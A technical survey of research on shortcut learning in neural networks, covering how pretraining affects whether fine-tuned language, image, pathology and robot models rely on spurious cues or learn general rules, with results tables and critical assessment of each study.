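A network can memorise rare counterexamples to a shortcut or learn a rule that covers them. Pretraining might favour learning the rule, since a pretrained model already represents many of the features the rule uses. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues found that it does, as long as the fine-tuning data contain enough counterexamples (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020). Most such comparisons use BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, so we can't infer from the scores what current models can do.

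### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

For natural language inference, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 393,000 pairs of MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where word overlap is a misleading cue for entailment. For paraphrase identification, they used 364,000 pairs of Quora questions as training data. Two questions made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases in these data, but not in the challenge set, PAWS. One PAWS pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

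RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. The team also trained a BERT from random weights. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, untrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
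| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped on HANS, and larger models and more text helped further. But the gains are smaller than they look, because the heuristics give the right answer on half of HANS. If BERT base was right on nearly all of that half, its overall accuracy of 62.5% means it got only about a quarter of the other half right, where the heuristics fail. RoBERTa large would have got a little over half of those examples right.

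Tu and colleagues then tested where the gain came from. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) The team ranked all the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, pairs with high but incomplete overlap had probably contributed to the gain too.

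The gains were also largest where counterexamples were most common. Of the 727 pairs, 85% contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic but not the two narrower ones. BERT base scored 75.8% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

BERT took longer to learn from counterexamples than from ordinary examples. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Its accuracy on held-out MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment also kept rising until about then, so BERT did not merely memorise the exceptions, even though the linear theory would allow that. Tu and colleagues left open why it didn't.

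### Harder counterexamples and multi-task training

On PAWS, pretraining brought almost no benefit, and BERT base did worse than the same model trained from scratch. The Quora data contain only 247 pairs like those in PAWS, and the pattern is harder to learn than the one in HANS. When fine-tuned directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS, and swapping two words can change their meaning in subtle ways.

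Tu and colleagues tried multi-task training as a remedy, in which one model learns from several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. Adding inference data to the Quora questions raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa base's from 42.6% to 51.7%, though even 51.7% is about what random guessing would give. With inference as the main task, BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa's did not improve.

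The extra data seem to have helped the models learn from the counterexamples in the main dataset. When the team deleted 228 of these from the Quora data, BERT's score on PAWS dropped from 45.9% to 38.2%, which removed most of the gain. Deleting 228 random pairs lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI, which was an auxiliary dataset here, also lowered it by 1.6 points, hardly more than deleting random pairs from MultiNLI did.

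### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how models behave when fine-tuned without any counterexamples to the shortcut, and how this depends on the amount of pretraining. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

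They fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using training sentences that a linguistic rule and a surface rule would sort identically. In one task, for example, the main verb ended in "-ing" in every sentence of the positive class, and "the" came before "a" in exactly those sentences. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. In the test sentences, the two rules gave different answers. These sentences also came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 that it always followed the surface rule.

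In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the class, most models learned both surface and grammatical features, though models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned two of the grammatical features poorly. In the ambiguous tasks, however, all the models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly used the surface rule. Only RoBERTa base used the grammatical rule with some regularity, and even it often used the surface one. A model can thus need far more pretraining to rely on a grammatical feature over a surface one than to learn it.

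Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule at a share between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, the surface rule was whether a sentence was in title case, and the linguistic rule was whether it had an irregular past-tense verb. Ten counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were enough for RoBERTa base, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

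The preference also depended on the cue. Most models did not use sentence length even without counterexamples, but they had a strong tendency to use capitalisation rather than grammar. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words rather than 1 billion or fewer, and its training text was also more varied, so the trend among the 12 models trained on smaller corpora is better evidence that the amount of text matters.

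Tu and colleagues had concluded that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa base sometimes did extrapolate here, probably because the form of a verb is a much simpler feature than entailment, which depends on grammar, word meaning and world knowledge together. Their conclusion therefore holds for the tasks they tested, but not for every feature.

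### Extractability and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed, as a general rule, that the easier the core feature is to extract compared with the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needs to adopt it. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the values received so far. A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits to transmit.

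Their first experiment used a small network, without pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, both features were equally easy (about 0.3 kilobits each), and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, that feature took about 398 kilobits to transmit, and the network kept following the cue even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

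They repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a simpler network that used pretrained word vectors. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, in 20 datasets with different pairs of cue and core feature. Relative extractability was again a statistically significant predictor of how well a model avoided the cue.

The rule explains how BERT can represent who did what to whom, as probes had found, and still follow word overlap. Word overlap is easier to use, and too few examples contradict it. The explanation is limited, however, because Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training a whole classifier on each feature. They found that the features a model learns easily alone are also the ones it adopts when features compete, which doesn't explain why pretraining makes some features easy to learn.

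### Why pretraining might help

BERT and RoBERTa learned by masked language modelling, in which the training software hides some of the tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the rest. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argued that this in itself works against cues that consist of single words. In hate-speech data, for instance, words such as "gay" or "black" are common in hateful comments, so their presence is a cue. Call the cue word *X*<sub>1</sub>, the rest of the sentence *X*<sub>2</sub> and the label *Y*. To predict the word when it is hidden, the model has to compute

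Π = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub>)

from the context. Chiang proved that if the context fully determines the label and the model computes Π exactly, then

I(Π; *Y*) ≥ I(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reasoning is short. Once Π is known, the context carries no further information about the cue word. The label depends only on the context, so whatever the cue word reveals about the label, Π reveals too. Chiang also proved that a simple classifier can learn from Π about as fast as from the cue itself. Pretraining would then give the network a feature of the context that is as easy to use as the cue and at least as informative.

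The proofs don't guarantee that a network will use this feature, so Chiang tested the idea by changing which words the software could hide. The table shows results on comments that mention a minority group. The false positive rate is the percentage of harmless comments that the model labeled hateful.

| Pretraining | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 46.3 |
| Any word may be hidden | 75.8 | 25.1 |
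| Some random words never hidden | 75.8 | 25.7 |
| Group names never hidden | 73.7 | 32.5 |

The false positive rate was 6.8 points higher when pretraining never hid the group names than when it never hid an equal number of random words, so hiding the names mattered. But pretraining without hiding them still gave most of the 21-point improvement over no pretraining, so Chiang's mechanism accounts for roughly a third of it. Accuracy barely changed between no pretraining and ordinary pretraining, so the pretrained model must have missed more hateful comments. Part of its lower false positive rate therefore came from calling fewer comments hateful.

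Another explanation starts from the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A model that learns from pretraining that "tasty" and "delicious" are near-synonyms could apply what it learns about one to the other. Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, tested this with an artificial language in which every meaning had two words. The two words occurred in the same contexts in one version of the pretraining text but not in the other, so only the first version contained evidence that they were synonyms.

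Models pretrained on the version with shared contexts needed fewer fine-tuning examples and did better on unfamiliar synonyms, though the advantage on synonyms shrank with more fine-tuning. Another test changed which meanings tended to occur together, which is closer to what happens when a cue stops working. Both pretrained models did better than an untrained one on this test, but the shared contexts made no difference. Randomly shuffling the pretrained weights removed nearly all the benefit, so the benefit did not come from having weights of a suitable size.

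The two researchers also replaced words, phrases and sentences in real test examples with paraphrases. They used BERT's predictions for a single hidden word to measure how different the original and the paraphrase were to the model before fine-tuning. The correlation between this difference and the change in the fine-tuned model's answer was below 0.15 on both MultiNLI and a set of film reviews. This is weaker evidence than the results from the artificial language, because predictions for a single hidden word may be too crude to capture the meaning of a sentence.

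In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) give a more general account, for a simple network in which each input feature has its own pair of weights, multiplied together. They proved that fine-tuning this network finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest total penalty, and that the penalty for using a feature is smaller if pretraining gave it a large weight. In one case covered by their formula, with small starting weights of equal size in both layers, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 1.81 on a feature that pretraining did not use and 0.23 on a feature that also had a weight of 1 after pretraining. The formula applies equally to core features and cues, so if pretraining relied on a feature that is a cue in the new task, the penalty for using that cue is smaller too.

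### Extrapolation and biased data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but cannot correct a bias within those data. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs fine-tuned only on daytime photographs must extrapolate to classify photographs taken at night. If instead 90% of the cats in the data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the data already contain every combination of animal and setting, and a model that fails on outdoor cats fails because of the bias in the data.

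Their theoretical case is again logistic regression. Each gradient step adds up multiples of the training inputs, so it can change the weights only in directions in which the training data vary. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent ends at

*ŵ* = *w*\* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the training inputs)

where *w*\* depends only on the training data. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it affects how the model treats inputs that vary in new directions. On inputs like those in the training data, every starting point leads to the same answers.

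This theorem doesn't cover the usual fine-tuning of a large network. The network's features change during training, and if it can classify every training example correctly, cross-entropy loss has no minimum. The evidence for applying the distinction to such networks therefore comes from experiments.

Effective robustness is how much more accurate a pretrained network is under changed conditions than its ordinary accuracy would predict. The prediction comes from networks trained from scratch, which usually fall along a line when their accuracy under changed conditions is plotted against their ordinary accuracy. A pretrained network on that line has zero effective robustness, but it can still be more accurate under changed conditions than a network trained from scratch if its ordinary accuracy is also higher.

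Effective robustness is how much a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that expected of models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on the original data. On modified ImageNet photographs, pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had a tint that never occurred in training. They had almost none when a tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test images, or when common classes became rare and rare ones common. Results were similar on images that had not been artificially modified. Some of 55 pretrained networks far exceeded the expected accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, none exceeded it by more than 1.8 percentage points, though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

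The results of Tu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since MultiNLI's counterexamples are part of the fine-tuning data and pretraining still helped. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that when counterexamples are very rare, learning from them is close to extrapolation. Their own data support this, since pretraining clearly helped only with the most strongly correlated tint, which gave 90% of the images the colour of their class. The ResNet-18 that relied on fur colour only when trained from scratch may be a similar case, because colour indicated the right class for 95% of its pictures. RoBERTa base's preference for grammar may be another, since the ambiguous tasks contained no counterexamples and the test sentences combined features in a new way.

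Bias and extrapolation are therefore hard to tell apart where shortcuts are strongest. If the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, the model can rely only on its earlier training. If they contain a few, pretraining can help the model learn from them. If they contain many, the data largely determine which rule the model learns, and a network trained from scratch has the same information.

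CelebA is biased because 24% of the women in it are blond but only 2% of the men. Fine-tuning a pretrained image model on the whole dataset gave it little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a dataset of only 64 images, all of women, in which each original photograph had a copy edited to show the opposite hair colour. The same pretrained model fine-tuned on these images was accurate and much more robust, and it extrapolated to men better than networks trained from scratch. The small dataset avoided the bias, and pretraining made up for its lack of variety.

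### Runs that differ only by chance

How well a fine-tuned model generalizes can depend on chance, even when the pretrained model and the data stay the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI examples, and any two runs gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. But their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where the lexical-overlap heuristic fails, and from 0% to 66% on sentences that swap subject and object.

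The team suggests that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that runs that did well on these pairs lie in a separate basin from those that did badly, with a region of higher loss between the two low-loss basins. Some of the variation may also come from stopping training early. These runs made only three passes through the data, and BERT was still improving on HANS at that point in experiments by Tu and colleagues.

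A benchmark score is therefore a poor way to choose among such runs. They span only 1.2 points on MultiNLI, so the score can hardly distinguish a run that fails every subject-object swap from one that gets two thirds of them right. Often the run with the top score is not even the best on ordinary data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that, among 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT base on a paraphrase task, the 15% with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The validation score was a better guide for BERT large, whose runs differed more in real quality.

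Finding a run that avoids a particular shortcut requires knowing what the shortcut is and testing for it. Because results on HANS vary between runs, comparing one run of each of two methods shows very little about which method is better.

### Prompted models and reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without fine-tuning it, and it got every lexical-overlap counterexample right. This result doesn't show that it would avoid the shortcut after fine-tuning on a dataset in which overlap nearly always meant entailment.

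Training after pretraining can also change which features a prompted model relies on. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested the original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions, using prompts whose examples fitted two rules at once. On film and product sentiment tasks, both models relied on sentiment over cues such as length. On MultiNLI, the original tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-trained version tended to use meaning. The extra training may have included similar tasks, so the difference need not reflect a general tendency to use meaning.

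*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' framework to language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and found the same bias towards features that are easy to extract.

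## Correlations that pretrained models bring with them: text, photographs and medical images

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues theorize that pretraining makes it easier for a fine-tuned network to use any feature that pretraining relied on, and some of those features may be shortcuts. To show that a shortcut comes from pretraining, researchers have to pretrain another model on data in which the suspected correlation is weaker or stronger, then check whether the model's errors change accordingly. This is expensive, and companies often keep their training data secret. Studies of image models have come closest to running this test.

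### Camera and compression traces in photographs

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that should capture what the picture shows. Other software uses embeddings to compare or classify pictures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained encoders and found that their embeddings also reflect how a picture was taken and stored.

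The team altered ImageNet photographs in ways that people often cannot see, for example by varying the strength of JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. They then trained a linear classifier to tell from the embedding which of six compression settings they had used. With the best encoders it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. To test for traces of the camera, they used photographs from Flickr and masked 95% of each, so that a classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. It still identified which of nine manufacturers had made the camera more than 20% of the time with every encoder pretrained on captioned images, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

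Whether such traces affect a prediction depends on how they are distributed among the classes. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same setting. Accuracy changed much more when the setting correlated with the class. If the training pictures of the correct class had a different setting from the test picture, and all the others had the same setting as the test picture, the most similar embeddings often belonged to pictures of the wrong class. Accuracy could improve when only the training pictures of the correct class had the same setting as the test picture.

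The type of camera had a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used the encoders to match each photograph with its partner. Every encoder did worse when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched. Accuracy could fall from nearly perfect to below 85%. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their compression tests are extreme, because they built a new training set for each test picture. They also could not say where the sensitivity came from.

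In a follow-up study, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced it to the training data. They first compared encoders trained on two versions of ImageNet, one with 1,000 classes and one with about 21,000. They measured the association between compression settings and classes using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 in the smaller version and 0.067 in the larger, and the encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression. However, the two versions differ in many other ways.

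The researchers therefore planted a cue in the training data. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes, so about 45 classes shared each setting and the cue could narrow down the class but not identify it. They then recompressed each training picture, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise, and trained a standard network on these pictures. Weak correlations did little harm, but as *p* rose further, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures and rose on test pictures recompressed by the same rule. The network's embeddings also contained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to the classes, so it had apparently learned to attend to fine traces in general.

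The difference arose in the later layers. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, a probe could recover the compression setting well from the early layers but less well from the later ones. In a network trained with a strong correlation, the probe's accuracy kept rising towards the output.

Real correlations are weaker than most of the planted ones, so a second experiment used unaltered pictures from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web. About 40 million of them include camera data, which correlates with the subject. For instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures, with associations between subject and camera data of 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166, and trained a network on each set to match pictures with captions. The strongest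 association consistently made the camera interfere more with recognising the subject, and the weakest tended to make it interfere less. This is good evidence that pretraining on natural correlations creates the sensitivity to cameras, although selecting the pictures also changed the mix of subjects.

Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions, usually by learning to give altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. They were the least sensitive to camera and compression, but some sensitivity remained, so labels and captions are not the only cause. Traces shared by the copies probably help to match them. Many of these encoders also train on pictures with heavy random changes of colour and sharpness, which hide the traces. When Stojnić and colleagues added such changes to ordinary ImageNet training, sensitivity fell sharply, and accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects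 rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to camera traces, since a network trained on greyscale pictures should do better on sketches anyway.

They could also reduce the sensitivity of already trained encoders by adding one linear layer, trained to hide the compression setting from a classifier. The layer reduced sensitivity to other traces too, and ordinary accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. However, the traces are sometimes useful. Networks trained with the strongest planted correlations were better at recognising AI-generated images, a task for which fine pixel-level traces are core features.

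### Hospitals and scanners

Correlations like these arise in medical images without anyone planting them, because each hospital has its own equipment and mix of patients. The best-known example is the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, which could recognise the hospital. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often collected the images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals.

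In both cases, the labelled data for the task contained the cue. Models for pathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, can instead bring the cue from pretraining. Laboratories stain and scan their slides differently, which makes their images distinguishable. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) examined ten publicly available models and found that all ten strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. A classifier could predict the centre from a model's representation more accurately than it could predict the type of cancer. Its predictions of the centre were 93 to 99% accurate for all but one model, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer.

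The centre could be decodable without affecting a diagnosis, so De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of classifiers built on these models. The mistakes came from images of other cancer types from the same centre, which the models represented as too similar to the image being classified. This arrangement arose from real slides, whereas Ramos and colleagues had to construct it for JPEG settings.

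The largest test of this kind is PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its main score, the robustness index, is based on which images lie close together in a model's representation. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the index measures how far biological features, such as tissue type, outweigh features specific to the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Performance still dropped across centres even when the researchers both standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations for differences between centres.

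Further training can undo much of the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the index for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366. The fine-tuned models ended at around 0.9, so those that started lowest gained the most. On one dataset, close neighbours became slightly less likely to belong to the same class, but this loss was small compared with the gain in robustness. The models must therefore have already contained the biological information, partly obscured by the centre's signature.

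A higher index does not guarantee better diagnoses at a new hospital. The review by Phuntsho and colleagues showed that few studies of adapted medical models test them at a new hospital. It also found no consistent advantage to updating all, some or none of a model's weights, so how much to fine-tune seems to matter less than what the fine-tuning data and objective encourage the model to learn.

An experiment with robots suggests that fine-tuning on narrow data can do harm. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained robot-control models on 500 simulated demonstrations of each task. When they then placed three to five irrelevant objects on the table, the success rate of one model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, fell from 94% to 61% at stacking and from 90% to 58% at making coffee. When fine-tuning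 also trained the model to direct its attention to the robot and the relevant objects, it succeeded 88% and 85% of the time with the irrelevant objects present. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts learned from the demonstrations. Unfamiliar objects could also confuse a robot that had learned no shortcuts, but the recovery shows that the model could do the tasks in a cluttered scene and that its broad pretraining had not been enough to make it do so.

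### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Some sentence patterns are more common in some subject areas than in others. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use this association. They define a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has this pattern, and so does the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern.

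The team controlled the association by fine-tuning three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They tested the models with each fact's own pattern and with a pattern from another subject area. They also replaced the pattern's words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and tried paraphrases with a different grammatical structure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

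| Model size | Pattern | Original words | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | right area | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1 billion | other area | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7 billion | right area | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7 billion | other area | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13 billion | right area | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13 billion | other area | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

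Accuracy with the original words fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern came from another area, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Substituting antonyms hardly changed accuracy as long as the pattern was right. But accuracy was low when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough.

The drop is hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording of the statements neutral. A statement about a country might contain only the claim that a place has "a fundamental association" with something, so the sentence pattern was the best indication of which fact was missing. When such a statement used the pattern for genres, even a careful human reader could not be sure that the missing word should be a country. The experiment therefore shows that models learn to use sentence patterns, but not that a pattern would override a clearly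 worded question.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using prompts from FlanV2, a public dataset for instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses). On a test of sentiment in tweets, with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo 2 scored 85% for in-domain patterns and 48% for cross-domain ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2.

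The result for OLMo 2 also has a problem, because the researchers did not know which patterns the model had seen with which items. They instead counted a pattern as in-domain if the model answered the item correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. A prompt that worked once is likely to work again with a few synonyms swapped in, whatever the reason it worked, so some gap between the two groups would appear even in a model that ignored grammar. On in-domain patterns, OLMo 2 also scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. By the researchers' own criteria, this suggests that the model relied more on particular words than on grammar.

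Both experiments concern fine-tuning data, so they provide little evidence about the effects of pretraining on ordinary text. Studies of which names appear together in a corpus provide more direct evidence.

### Names that occur together

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six details such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined a detail; otherwise the detail was random. The team trained language models of various sizes from scratch on texts describing half of these people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions and to say "I don't know" when asked about people who were not in the texts.

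As ρ rose, the models less often responded that they did not know the answer when asked about people absent from their training data. They also made more mistakes about people who were in the training data, even though it described each person in 50 different texts. Models with 1 billion parameters were no more resistant to these effects than models with 100 million. False answers also became harder to detect, both with methods based on low confidence and with probes of the models' activations.

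The errors about known people are the clearer sign of a shortcut, since the models had the information and could have used it. For strangers, high confidence is partly justified if ρ is 0.9 and they follow the same pattern, because the surname then gives the right answer at least 90% of the time. The harm falls on people who do not fit the pattern, as it does on men with breast cancer.

Nobody can set ρ in a commercial model's training data, so Wang, Dong and colleagues used Wikipedia as a substitute. They gave GPT-5 and three other models questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and took the most common of ten responses. For the names in the question and the names in the model's answer, they calculated

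overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

As the overlap increased, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. In the two open models whose internal signals the team could examine, false answers with the greatest overlap were the hardest to detect, and most detection methods did barely better than chance on them.

This finding agrees with the experiment on invented people but is weaker evidence. Names often appear together because a fact connects them, so how often they do also reflects how well documented an answer is. Wikipedia is only part of these models' training data, and the researchers did not change how often any names appeared together.

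Another approach is to remove test questions that models could answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang and colleagues studied questions that require two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can work out the year and then the host, but it might also answer "the United States" because that name often appears near hers. The team therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have occurred together in the training text, and had the models answer without writing out any steps.

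The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer linking them was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Models can thus connect facts without help from co-occurrence, but a high score on unfiltered questions doesn't show that they have done so. The models did much better when they could write out the intermediate step.

### Orbits and Newton's laws

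A model can also learn to predict well from its training data without learning a rule that helps with other tasks, even if nobody can identify a particular cue it relies on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits accurately as ellipses, but Newton's laws explained them and applied to many other problems. The study asked whether a network that predicts orbits is more like Kepler's description or Newton's laws.

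Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a sequence of positions, and the transformer had to predict the next one. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned, they used an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes that look for information in a model's activations, it examines how the model learns. The researchers fine-tune the model many times, each time on a small dataset with different made-up labels that depend only on the true state of the system. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A model that has learned to think in terms of states should generalise from a few labels accordingly. In the simplest case, where the labels are 0 or 1, the probe measures

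respecting states: P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states: 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both matter, because a model that always predicts 0 would respect states perfectly but never distinguish them.

For orbits, which need a more general version of the probe, the researchers used 100 such datasets. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. It also did poorly when fine-tuned to predict the force on a planet. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), where *m*<sub>1</sub> is a mass. A comparison model given the true state as input yielded Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network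 had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

The strange formulas are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a search for a formula will return one even when the predictions are mostly noise. In the force test, a network given only positions can hardly work out the size of the force on an unfamiliar planet, even if it has learned Newton's laws. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. The comparison model was given the masses, so it did not have this problem.

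The experiments with the board game Othello are easier to interpret, since the moves so far determine the board. A transformer trained on game records nearly always predicted legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for respecting states, about the same as a transformer without pretraining. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing them, compared with 0.84 without pretraining. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves does not require telling such boards apart, so pretraining did little to teach the network to distinguish them. This is a handicap when a new task depends on the whole board, such as determining which player has more pieces.

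Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute what the orbit results imply, arguing in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only linear probes on the networks' activations. In tests on fluids and orbits under new conditions, the probes recovered physical quantities, including the way gravity weakens with the square of distance, with correlations above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could be as low as 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning had made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

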